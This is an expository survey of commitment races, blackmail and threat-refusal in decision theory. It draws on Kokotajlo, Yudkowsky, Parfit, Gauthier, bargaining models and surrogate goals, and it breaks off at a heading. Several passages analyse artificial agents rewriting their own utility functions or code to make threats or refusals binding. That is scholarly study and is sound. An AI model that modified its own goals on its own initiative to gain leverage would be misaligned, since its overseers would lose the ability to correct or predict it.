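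Kokotajlo gives several reasons why races might be a problem among artificial agents, even though threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Artificial agents could make a lifelong commitment just by altering their code, and others might find it easier to believe. Some would be hard to retaliate against. They might also care less about their reputations, especially if they did not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit signs of weakness. He adds that people do make brutal threats, particularly where there is no government to stop them. He does not claim to be certain that the problem is big, and describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

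### Accepting an unfair demand only some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who devised timeless decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In his example, he and another player have $10 to divide. He considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for half. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky would respond the same way whenever they committed.

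An agent that considers $50 a fair share of $100 would accept a demand for $80 with a probability just under 5/8. The demander then expects just under $80 × 5/8 = $50. The agent expects about $20 × 5/8 = $12.50, compared with $20 if it always gave in. The policy therefore costs the agent about $7.50 on average each time somebody makes the demand anyway.

The agent recovers this loss if the policy deters enough people. Suppose everyone would demand $80 from an agent known to give in, and that a share x of them still do so when they know about the policy, while the rest settle for an equal split. The agent then averages 50(1 − x) + 12.5x dollars, which is more than the $20 it would get by giving in as long as x is below 80%, so it needs to deter more than one demander in five. If it refused every such demand outright, it would need to deter more than two in five.

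The policy deters the demander only if the demander knows about it before committing itself. If the demander bound itself to $80 without knowing, the policy can't change the demand, and the talks fail 3/8 of the time. This case worries Kokotajlo because an agent in a race commits early so that what it later learns about others won't weaken its position.

The demander must also be very sure of the agent's policy. If the agent accepts with a probability of 62%, just under 5/8, a demander that is certain of this expects $49.60 from asking for $80, which is 40 cents less than from asking for half. If the demander sees even a 2% chance that the agent will always give in, it expects about $50.21 and makes the demand. An agent that wants to deter less certain opponents has to refuse more often. If they think there is a 25% chance that it will always give in, the agent must accept less than half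 the time, and it then expects less than $10 whenever somebody makes the demand anyway. If they think the chance is above 5/8, even a policy of always refusing won't deter them.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky's policy depends on what counts as a fair share, and two reasonable agents may disagree about that. Miller and colleagues point out how hard it is to distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining. An opponent who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but a player who asks for $50, or a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95, also refuses to deal below a certain price.

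Suppose the other side sincerely believes that it deserves $60, perhaps because it did more of the work, while the agent believes in an equal split. When the other side asks for $60, the agent accepts just under 5/6 of the time, so about one deal in six is lost. On average, the agent gets about $33.33 and the other side about $50. This loss is much smaller than the loss from a war between two agents that can never back down, but it grows quickly as the disagreement widens. If each side believes that it deserves $80, each considers $20 fair for the other and accepts a demand for $80 only a quarter of the time. The side making the demand then gets $20 on average, and the side answering it gets $5.

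The other side can follow the same policy. If it thinks $60 is its fair share and the agent offers an equal split, the agent is taking $50 where the other side considers $40 fair, so the other side accepts just under 4/5 of the time. The agent expects slightly less than $40 from this offer, but would get $40 for certain by conceding $60. It therefore has a reason to concede more than half, even though the policy was meant to get the other side to ask for half.

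A participant in the discussion raised a general form of this objection. Yudkowsky's policy gives opponents an incentive to accept his idea of fairness, but an opponent can give him an incentive to accept theirs by punishing him in proportion to how far his idea is from theirs. Yudkowsky replied that he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to be more sophisticated than the other, and that he would refuse offers from an opponent who tried. The objector agreed that an agent could do this, but saw no reason to expect most agents to. The idea that nobody should profit from being more sophisticated is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and agents with different starting beliefs may not share it.

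Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these cases well. But he replied that Yudkowsky's reasoning isn't consequentialist in the narrow sense Kokotajlo meant, and that the AI systems people actually build may be. Their designers might use a textbook decision theory in which each player makes the best reply to what the others do. Or a system might pick up such habits early because they work well enough when it deals with nobody else. By the time it could adopt something better, it might already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in one.

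He also saw grounds for optimism, because an agent gains from an exploitative commitment only if it expects to meet others who will yield. If it expects many of them to have defences against exploitation, the commitment mostly leads to fights. This fits the $80 game, where an agent does better to keep its original utility function once it believes that more than 60% of the others have rewritten theirs.

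Yudkowsky conceded that he doesn't know how to resolve a structural problem here. He said he had described properties a solution should have but couldn't derive one from first principles. His answer refutes the claim that an early commitment must always win, since an opponent can make such a commitment unprofitable, but it doesn't establish that two agents who have never met will choose compatible policies.

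Another suggestion in the discussion was that agents commit to a procedure instead of a share. When two agents met, they would first agree on a description of their situation and then apply a solution such as Nash's to it. An agent could make this commitment early and still use what it learned later. But the two would still have to choose the same solution, and in the $100 example with a $50 limit, that choice changes each agent's share by $16.67.

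### How much toughness survives

Economists have asked what happens if people can become tougher by degrees instead of choosing between one extreme demand and none. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, model a population of randomly matched bargainers who differ in toughness. Opponents can see a bargainer's toughness and adjust to it, so toughness may bring material gains and spread. For a broad class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

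In *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) give an example in which a seller and a buyer each know privately what an item is worth to them and bargain by submitting sealed prices. With the values scaled to lie between $0 and $100, and every value in that range equally likely, they trade only if the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which happens 9/32, or 28%, of the time. A tough seller bargains as if the item were worth ε more to her than it is, and a tough buyer bargains as if it were worth τ less to him. Each side knows how tough the other is, but not exactly what the item is worth to the other.

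The seller's average gain, in hundreds of dollars and measured by what the item is really worth to her, is

(9/128)(1 − ε − τ)³ + (9/32)ε(1 − ε − τ)²

The first term is the seller's gain as she sees it while bargaining. The second term corrects this by adding the extra ε she really gains whenever she sells. Raising ε makes a sale less likely but improves the price she gets if she does sell. The buyer's gain has the same form with ε and τ swapped, and the two best replies meet where ε and τ are both 1/10, or $10. The table shows the average gains the formula implies if each side is either tough by $10 or not tough at all, with the seller's gain first.

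| | Buyer not tough | Buyer tough by $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller not tough | $7.03, $7.03 | $5.13, $7.40 |
| Seller tough by $10 | $7.40, $5.13 | $5.40, $5.40 |

Here the best reply to a tough opponent is to be tough as well, whereas in the $80 game it was to give way. Being tough brings $5.40 instead of $5.13, because two moderately tough bargainers still trade fairly often. As Heifetz and colleagues note, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma: both sides become tough, and both would be better off if neither had. The chance of a trade falls from 28% to 18%, and the total gain falls from $14.06 to $10.80.

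This model has no race, because toughness is advantageous regardless of which side adopts it first. The model also suggests that mutual rewriting need not be catastrophic if the rewrites are small. But an agent that could choose between a mild distortion and a flat refusal to take less than $80 might prefer the refusal if it expected to be first. The model can't represent that choice, because it allows only a fixed addition to or subtraction from what the item is worth.

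If an outsider subsidises each completed trade, both sides become tougher because there is more to gain by holding out. In this example, the subsidy that produces the largest real gains is about $17 for each side if neither side can become tougher. If both can, Heifetz and colleagues find that the best subsidy is about $33, and each side's toughness rises from $10 to about $17.

### Delegates and conditional commitments

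In the $80 game, each agent could choose only between a greedy rewrite and none at all. With more kinds of commitment, both sides may be able to bind themselves without losing anything. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which each player hires a delegate under a contract that everyone knows. The delegate resembles an agent with a modified utility function, since it pursues whatever the contract rewards. They show that every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. They demonstrate this with two firms competing in a market.

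In the $100 example, each side might hire a negotiator and pay them only for deals that bring in at least $50. Neither side could then gain by telling its negotiator to hold out for more, because the other side's negotiator would refuse. But the same is true if one contract requires at least $80 and the other at least $20. Publicly known contracts can therefore prevent waste without settling who gets the larger share.

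The equal split is also unstable. An agent that has rewritten itself to refuse less than $50 gets nothing from an opponent who insists on $80, while an agent with its original function gets $20. Against any other opponent in this game, the two do equally well. An agent that might meet an opponent already committed to $80, and cannot influence that opponent, therefore does better to keep its original function. If every agent reasons this way, none will commit to refusing less than $50, and demanding $80 becomes profitable again.

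Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, gives a general treatment of games in which players first commit by ruling out some of their own strategies, then play the game that remains. Renou describes all the payoffs that can arise in equilibrium, and shows that players who can commit can reach an efficient outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, find that in some games commitment leads to outcomes better than every Nash equilibrium of the original game. They also find that the length of the commitment process doesn't affect which outcomes the players can reach.

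Ruling out one's own options doesn't help in every game. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) explain that it can work when giving up a threat encourages others to cooperate, but that it can't bring about mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. If one player rules out defecting, the other can defect safely and still does better that way than by cooperating.

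Promises can also do harm. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, in which players commit to outcome-dependent payments before they choose their actions. If they make these commitments simultaneously and without limit, even a game that had an efficient equilibrium may end up with inefficient ones, because each player uses its commitments to shift the result in its own favour.

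Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments can achieve more. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or do without. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate, even though they play only once.

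Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. A shop may promise to match whatever price its competitor has posted, since the posted price is part of the advertisement. They prove that, under this restriction, every two-player game has a set of voluntary commitments that can produce any feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the other did its worst.

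In the $80 game, an agent can always secure $20 by keeping its function. The theorem therefore allows an equal split, an 80–20 split, and the wasteful average of $32 each. Kalai and colleagues show how players can share a prize when every single outcome favours one of them, using a game in which each player can fight or relinquish. Two fighters get 2 each, a lone fighter gets 10 and leaves the other with 0, and if both relinquish they get nothing. The players can average 5 each by committing to a lottery that decides who relinquishes, provided neither can bias the draw.

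Kokotajlo cites the corresponding theorem for repeated games to support his view that repetition doesn't always remove the advantage of committing first. When nearly any division can be an equilibrium, the players tend to get the one they expect, and whoever commits first may determine what they expect.

Zhu and colleagues see practical difficulties in conditional commitments. Players have to reveal their commitments or even their source code, and two commitments that depend on each other may create an endless loop. In their own design, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The agents carry out the plan if everyone commits, and otherwise they all choose freely. The researchers prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma and is better for both players than the other equilibria.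 In their experiments, artificial agents that learned by trial and error under these rules cooperated more successfully than agents trained by several other methods.

An agent gains nothing by proposing first under these rules, because no proposal binds anybody until all have agreed. Two agents that each proposed to take $80 would fail to agree and then bargain as they would have anyway. But the rules apply only after the agents have joined. An agent that had already rewritten itself to refuse less than $80 would decline every plan that gave it less, and the other side would again have to choose between $20 and nothing.

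## Refusing threats, with and without a changed utility function

Once someone has committed to a demand, an agent can't undo that commitment, but it may be able to discourage such demands beforehand by rewriting its utility function so that yielding gives it disutility. This works like the rewrite in the deterrence game, except that it makes a refusal credible instead of a threat.

### A penalty for paying

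Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 points from the agent and threatens to take away 30 if it refuses. Carrying out the threat would also leave the blackmailer worse off, so it prefers not to threaten anyone who is sure to refuse. The agent's original utility function, U, assigns −10 to giving in and −30 to refusing. The agent therefore gives in, and a blackmailer that knows this makes the demand.

Now the agent adds a penalty k for paying. Paying scores −10 − k under the modified function, U', and refusing still scores −30, so the agent will refuse if k is above 20. A blackmailer that sees the penalty has nothing to gain from a threat, and the agent gets 0 instead of −10.

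Some blackmailers may threaten and punish regardless, because they overlook the penalty, enjoy doing harm or have also bound themselves. If q is their share, an agent with the penalty averages −30q as measured by U. An agent that kept U would always face the demand and get −10, so the rewrite helps only when q is below 1/3. The average with the penalty is −3 when q is 10% and −15 when q is 50%.

In general, q has to be below the demand divided by the harm. If the blackmailer asked for 25, the limit would rise to 5/6, and if it asked for 1, the limit would fall to 1/30. A small demand backed by a severe threat is therefore the hardest to resist in this way, unless paying once would lead the blackmailer to make further demands.

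A penalty barely above 20 also fails against smaller demands. With a penalty of 21, a blackmailer that asks for 8 instead of 10 will get it, since paying scores −29 and refusing −30. The agent refuses every demand backed by this harm only if the penalty is at least 30. With a penalty of 30, a blackmailer able to do harm of 100 could still collect 10, because paying would score −40 and refusing −100. A penalty of 1,000 would make the agent refuse that demand too, but the agent would then accept a loss of 900, as measured by U, to avoid paying 10.

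A large bonus for refusing would lead the agent to welcome the conflict, just as a large bonus for retaliating would. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, gives a more everyday reason to use penalties rather than bonuses. He models a commitment as a change to the utility function that lowers the value of breaking the commitment and affects nothing else. If keeping a commitment earned a bonus, people would have reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

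Pruss then imagines an agent that can lower its utilities but never raise them. The agent can benefit by lowering the value of giving in to blackmail, which deters blackmailers who predict its behaviour well and would not threaten it if they foresaw a refusal. Pruss compares this to building a robot that painfully zaps its owner whenever he pays a blackmailer. Lowering all its utilities by the same amount would not help, since the agent would make the same choices as before and be worse off.

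Such an agent has no reason to undo the change if a demand comes anyway. Suppose its penalty is 21, so that paying scores −31 and refusing −30. To get itself to pay, it would have to lower the value of refusing below −31, and it would then end up with −31 instead of −30. Cancelling the penalty would help, but the agent can't raise a utility. This restriction matters most for the hedonistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues. Without it, they would drop the penalty as soon as the blackmailer arrived. A realistic agent doesn't need the restriction, because it scores paying at −31 whatever function it might adopt later.

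### Telling blackmail from a price

The agent has to specify which payments carry the penalty. If it penalised every payment demanded by someone who would otherwise leave it with a worse outcome, it could never buy anything. Miller and colleagues' barista, for example, won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95, so the customer must pay or go without.

One possible test of whether a statement is a threat is whether carrying it out would hurt the speaker. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls "I will do X unless you do Y" a warning if X would be worse for you but not for the speaker, and a threat if X would be worse for both. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses a similar test and illustrates it with two farmers. A farmer who tells his neighbour "I won't help with your harvest unless you help with mine" makes no threat, because helping without return would be a pure loss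 to him. But suppose the neighbour stops helping to maintain the lane they share, expecting him to do all the work. If he replies that he will let the lane decay, he is making a threat, because he would rather maintain it alone than lose it.

Another test, from Pruss's description of blackmail, is whether the speaker would have kept quiet if sure the listener would refuse. A third is whether the listener is worse off than if the speaker had kept quiet. The table applies all three tests to four cases.

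| Case | Would carrying it out hurt the speaker? | Would the speaker have kept quiet if sure of a refusal? | Is the listener worse off than if the speaker had kept quiet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer with no other use for a secret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmailer who will otherwise sell the secret to a newspaper | No | Yes | No |
| Shop that won't sell a $3.95 latte for $3 | Yes | Yes | No |
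| Farmer who threatens to let the lane decay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the latte costs $1 to make, a shop that turns down $3 gives up $2 in profit and leaves the customer without coffee. Both are worse off than if it had sold, so the price counts as a threat by Parfit's definition. Parfit might accept this, since one of his examples is someone who won't cooperate without the largest share. But an agent that refused all such threats could hardly trade with anyone who made a profit.

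The same test fails to identify a threat from a blackmailer that has rewritten its own utility function. If the blackmailer now values publishing secrets, publishing is no longer worse for it by the new function, so its threat counts as a warning. The victim could apply the test to the original function instead, but would have to know what that function was.

Pruss's test goes wrong when the blackmailer has a newspaper ready to publish the secret. If he foresaw a refusal, he would make no threat, but only because he would go straight to the newspaper. The penalty then prevents no harm, and the agent loses 30 when it could have lost 10.

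The test also excludes the share q of blackmailers who threaten whether or not the agent would pay. If the agent could recognise them, it would pay them and refuse the rest, so its average payoff would be −10q instead of −30q. But then every other blackmailer would want to pass for one of them. A blackmailer could also rewrite itself to actually become one, which would bring back the race to commit first.

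Asking what would have happened without the demand avoids these mistakes, but the two sides may disagree about the answer. Suppose the other side insists on $80 out of $100. If they would otherwise have split the money equally, agreeing leaves the agent $30 worse off, and the demand looks like blackmail. But if they would otherwise never have dealt with each other, the agent gains $20 by agreeing, and the demand looks like a hard bargain.

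Under all three tests, the farmer's threat about the lane is blackmail, although he only wants his neighbour to keep doing a share of the work. The agent's own threat in the deterrence game is also blackmail under these tests, so a rival that had made itself refuse all such threats would attack despite certain retaliation. To exempt defensive threats, the rule would need a standard for who had wronged whom, and agents can disagree about that as easily as about what counts as bullying.

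### The coconut

Refusing to give in to threats can deter most of them and still be ruinous when it fails to deter one. Parfit uses such a case to ask whether an act is rational because it was rational to become someone who would do it. He starts from the Self-interest Theory, on which the rational act is the one the agent can expect to be best for itself. He also supposes that people can't deceive each other and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves.

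In such a world, a person can gain by becoming what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, somebody who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. Others believe his threats and give way. The worst threat-fulfillers could enslave people by threatening to destroy everybody, themselves included. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, somebody who always ignores threats, even when doing so is worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who sees this won't threaten a threat-ignorer, since the threat would be ignored and he would have to carry it out.

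Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom is a threat-fulfiller who uses a bomb to make the other his slave. Killing the master would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. The master has to leave the slave a life just worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. In the terms used above, the demand is nearly as large as the harm, so the limit on q is close to 1, and the slave should become a threat-ignorer even if this might well fail. Parfit remarks that the master was foolish not to threaten beforehand that he would ignore such a change.

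The slave makes himself someone who ignores threats, and this frees him. Then the master briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave knows that the master will do it but refuses anyway, and both die.

Parfit concludes that the refusal is irrational, since it is disastrous for the man who refuses and better for no one. The man is not irrational, because he acts on a belief he had good reason to acquire. Parfit calls him "rationally irrational". He uses the example to argue that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself believe it rational.

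Gauthier took the opposite view. He judged dispositions by whether they benefit the person who has them, and acts by whether they come from such a disposition. He mainly wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even at a loss, but the argument also applies to ignoring threats. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) reports that Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational, and wrote of the example, "We are unmoved".

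Gauthier later revised his view to require that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. The man with the coconut loses that reason when he hears the fatal threat, so he may give in. Parfit replies with a version of the story in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life. Acquiring the disposition then did benefit him on the whole, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still let himself be blown up. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man could give up the coconut and soon be free. Refusing would now gain him nothing, even though the disposition helped him in the past.

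Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is beneficial to have it. This gives the right answer in the coconut case, but Parfit argues that it would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. Someone who can break a promise quickly and in secret would do better, at that moment, without a disposition to keep it.

Parfit considers a threat-ignorer who makes an exception and gives in whenever refusing would be disastrous. He cites Gauthier's reply that any such qualification may make the disposition less useful. A master who knew about the exception would threaten a disaster.

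### Whether a useful disposition justifies the act

Parfit uses an example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless. Until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to save them. Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts achieve nothing. On Gauthier's view, the acts would still be rational because they come from a useful disposition.

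The same dispute arose over nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis agrees with most of what Gauthier says about deterrence but rejects the step he calls vital. According to Parfit, Lewis accepts that it can be rational to intend to retaliate, but denies that this makes retaliation rational. Lewis also observes that the puzzle disappears if retaliating would serve a genuine purpose, such as protecting a reputation the agent has staked on it.

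Gauthier answered that somebody who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. This reply fits the coconut case well, because the master's lapse has already kept the disposition from deterring the threat, and refusing can no longer influence anyone.

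Parfit's threat-ignorer has changed his belief about what is rational and still knows that refusing is worse for him, whereas an agent that rewrites its utility function to include a large enough penalty for yielding has changed what it wants. If rationality means serving one's present utility function, the agent's refusal is rational even without Gauthier's argument. If rationality means doing what is best for oneself, as on the Self-interest Theory, the refusal may still be irrational, because an explosion that kills someone is no better for them if they wanted to refuse.

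### A limit on rational policies

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier revises his earlier position and holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if the agent does better by carrying it out than if it had never made the commitment. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help with the harvest meets this condition, since he would otherwise have harvested alone. The farmer who carries out his threat to let the lane decay does not, since he would have done better to make no threat and maintain the lane himself. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a failed threat is normally irrational, and he withdraws his earlier defence of deterrence.

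Gauthier's 1994 theory leaves room for threats that belong to a general policy, although MacIntosh (2022) says that it supported only assurances, while the 1984 theory supported both assurances and threats. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose by retaliating once and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where one failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. A rational agent would not carry out such a threat, so it can't sincerely make one.

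Gauthier suggests that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them, but he doesn't work this out. In the blackmail example, suppose the agent would have paid five blackmailers 10 each without a policy of refusing. If the policy deters four of them and the fifth does 30 of harm, the agent is 20 better off, so by Gauthier's test it should refuse. If only two blackmailers would have come, the policy leaves it 10 worse off, and it should pay. With a threatened harm of 300, refusing would pass the test only if the agent would otherwise have paid more than 30 times.

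So a blackmailer could defeat this kind of policy by threatening a large enough harm. An agent with a penalty of 300 for paying would still refuse when threatened with a harm of 300, because its choice doesn't depend on whether the rewrite has been worthwhile by U. For the same reason, it would keep refusing even after the rewrite had become a disaster.

### Refusing with the original function

An updateless agent can refuse without changing its utility function. It uses U in advance to score a policy of paying at −10 and a policy of refusing at −30q, so it refuses when q is below 1/3. The rewrite has the same limit because both methods use U to compare the same two futures. Once a blackmailer has made the demand, the rewritten agent refuses because it now prefers refusing, while the updateless agent refuses even though it still scores paying at −10 and refusing at −30.

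Gauthier defends this sort of resolve with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you drink. But if you expect to reconsider in the morning, you know you won't drink, so you can't form the intention. Gauthier points out that, for a million dollars, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube ready to deliver the toxin. He argues that it would surely be better just to make up your mind to drink it.

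By the same reasoning, an agent that would benefit from a penalty for paying would do better to refuse without one, which avoids the penalty's effects on its other choices. Kavka and others reply that drinking the toxin is still irrational once the agent has the money. If they are right, an agent that knows it is rational may be unable to form the intention to refuse, and would then need the straps or the rewrite.

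Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses in which agents can bind themselves. They may have extra acts available that settle what they will do later, such as rewriting their utility function, or they may have the willpower to carry out any plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice relies on willpower, since it holds that following through on a plan can be rational even once doing so has become harmful.

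Meacham discusses a claim by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that it doesn't count against a decision theory if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. In their example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she will lose 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some finite number. A defender of standard decision theory could similarly blame an agent's losses from blackmail on its inability to rewrite itself.

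Meacham thinks we should reject this defence, which he compares to an earlier and equally doubtful one that relied on agents being able to randomise. His discussion also shows that binding does not always help. If a predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, an agent that considers only the effects of its choices sees no way to influence that prediction, even if it can bind itself. Similarly, a rewrite comes too late if the blackmailer has already predicted that the agent will pay. Meacham's own theory, cohesive decision theory, avoids the problem by recommending that agents act as they would have bound themselves to act, whether or not they had the chance.

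### What a decision can do by itself

An agent that has only decided to refuse a threat can change its mind, so its resolve needs some explanation. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) discusses a modern Ulysses who is walking home to dinner and knows he will want to join his friends when he passes a bar called the Sirens. The philosopher Jon Elster would advise him to take another route, which removes the option of joining them. Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision to go home already removes that option. Verbeek objects that if this were true, nobody could fail to carry out a genuine decision.

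On Verbeek's own view, Ulysses can still enter the bar, but his decision to go home makes doing so irrational. People make plans because they have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, and plans would be useless if people kept reconsidering them. Ulysses should therefore keep to his plan unless he learns something new. Deciding to go home differs from rewriting a utility function because, as Verbeek stresses, the decision doesn't change how desirable home and the bar are.

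Critics call this bootstrapping, because it seems that nobody can create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Verbeek accepts that people sometimes can. He imagines a mother who has one treat for two equally deserving children and decides to toss a coin, with heads for Peter and tails for Jane. If the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, but only because she had decided to assign tails to Jane.

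This account gives less support to somebody who has decided to refuse blackmail. Ulysses has reason to distrust his later judgement, but the blackmailer's victim may judge correctly that paying loses 10 and refusing loses 30. Verbeek says that an 11-year-old boy who finds girls yucky, but expects to change his mind, has no reason to bind himself against the change, because his later judgement will be sound. The demand may also be new information, since the victim learns from it that this blackmailer was not deterred. A victim who expects to panic has the kind of reason Verbeek describes, but one who expects to stay calm needs some other reason to stand firm.

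### Decision theory or "commitment theory"

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) proposes a different way to describe updateless agents. LessWrong is an online forum whose members developed several theories of such agents, including functional decision theory. Schmied starts from the claim that everybody agrees it would be good to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts well. An agent could therefore make one "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Commitment theory would study how agents should make their later selves act irrationally, while decision theory would study which choices are rational.

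Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now dead, has left the last person in the universe two transparent boxes, and she must take one. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take her hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb if the predictor expected her to choose the right-hand one, and is otherwise empty. She can see the bomb. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

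She would have committed beforehand to taking the left-hand box, since this would almost certainly have spared her the cleaning, with only a minute risk of death. Functional decision theory therefore recommends that she take it now and burn to death. Many critics find this absurd. Schmied thinks they may find her choice easier to understand if she acts out of loyalty to her past self, without any claim that this is the rational choice or that she can change the past. The case resembles Parfit's coconut, but the commitment is much less likely to go wrong and brings a smaller benefit.

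Wei Dai, whose earlier work on updatelessness Schmied cites, objected in the comments that the proposal concedes too much. Dai thinks a more elegant account may still be possible, on which an agent simply does what is rational at all times, and does not want to accept that agents should force their later selves to be irrational until that account is ruled out. Dai also fears that compromising now to win people over would cause more confusion later. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one concerning decisions and one concerning commitments. Schmied doesn't prefer the new framing, and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

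The disagreement is much like the one between Parfit and Gauthier. Schmied, like Parfit, holds that an agent can have good reason to become someone who will act irrationally. Dai hopes for the kind of theory Gauthier wanted, in which the agent never has to work around its own rationality. The disagreement makes no difference to a blackmailer, because the agent refuses in either case.

The scope of the great commitment is a more practical difficulty. Schmied admits that what would have been "good to have precommitted to" is still vague. One commenter asks whether making the commitment has just bound them to demand $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. That would be a good commitment to have made if everyone else gave way, but a bad one if they had all made it too.

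### Choosing between a rewrite and a policy

A policy of refusing threats can help even when the blackmailer makes its prediction too early for a rewrite to influence it. Suppose a blackmailer the agent doesn't yet know about predicts whether the agent will pay, and makes the demand only if it expects payment. If the prediction is right 90% of the time, an agent that pays faces the demand 90% of the time and averages −9. An updateless agent that refuses faces it 10% of the time and averages −3, assuming the blackmailer always carries out the threat. Refusing is better as long as the prediction is right more than 75% of the time. An agent that can refuse only by rewriting itself gains nothing by doing so after the demand arrives, so it pays.

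Keeping U also lets the agent treat different cases differently, whereas a rewrite can include only the exceptions that the agent foresaw. When a blackmailer would otherwise sell the secret to a newspaper, an updateless agent can see that refusing deters nobody, and pay the 10. An agent rewritten to penalize every payment refuses and loses 30. If reliable evidence shows that half of all blackmailers now punish regardless, the updateless agent can follow a policy of paying in those conditions, while the rewritten agent goes on refusing and averages −15.

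Rewriting its utility function works even for an agent with no special resolve. The agent also doesn't have to work out, once threatened, what it would have chosen before it knew about the threat. That question may have no clear answer, because it depends on how much of its present knowledge the agent should set aside.

A rewrite may also be easier for others to check. A blackmailer that can read the agent's utility function will see a penalty of 30 for paying. An updateless agent has the same utility function as an agent that pays, so a blackmailer that reads only the function can't tell them apart. It would have to examine how the agent makes decisions, or predict its behaviour in some other way.

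An agent that can edit itself might therefore change how it makes decisions and leave its utility function alone. It would keep the flexibility of a policy and would no longer have to rewrite itself for each new kind of threat. But if it had previously considered only the effects of its choices, it would have no reason to make the new method cover predictions that others made before the change. Whichever method it uses, it still loses 30 whenever a blackmailer carries out the threat anyway, unless it can redirect the threat towards something that matters less.

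## Redirecting threats to a harmless target

An agent can give a blackmailer something else to threaten, which limits the damage if the blackmailer carries out the threat. The agent adds a goal that its original utility function, U, does not contain, and cares about it as much as about whatever the blackmailer would otherwise have attacked. If the blackmailer then attacks the new goal, the attack does no harm as measured by U.

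Researchers call the added goal a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, which studies worst-case risks from advanced AI. Baumann (2017) first published the idea and named it, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

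In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her utility function to U' = U + V, where V heavily penalizes the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she dreads the sphere as much as death. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

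### What the agent saves

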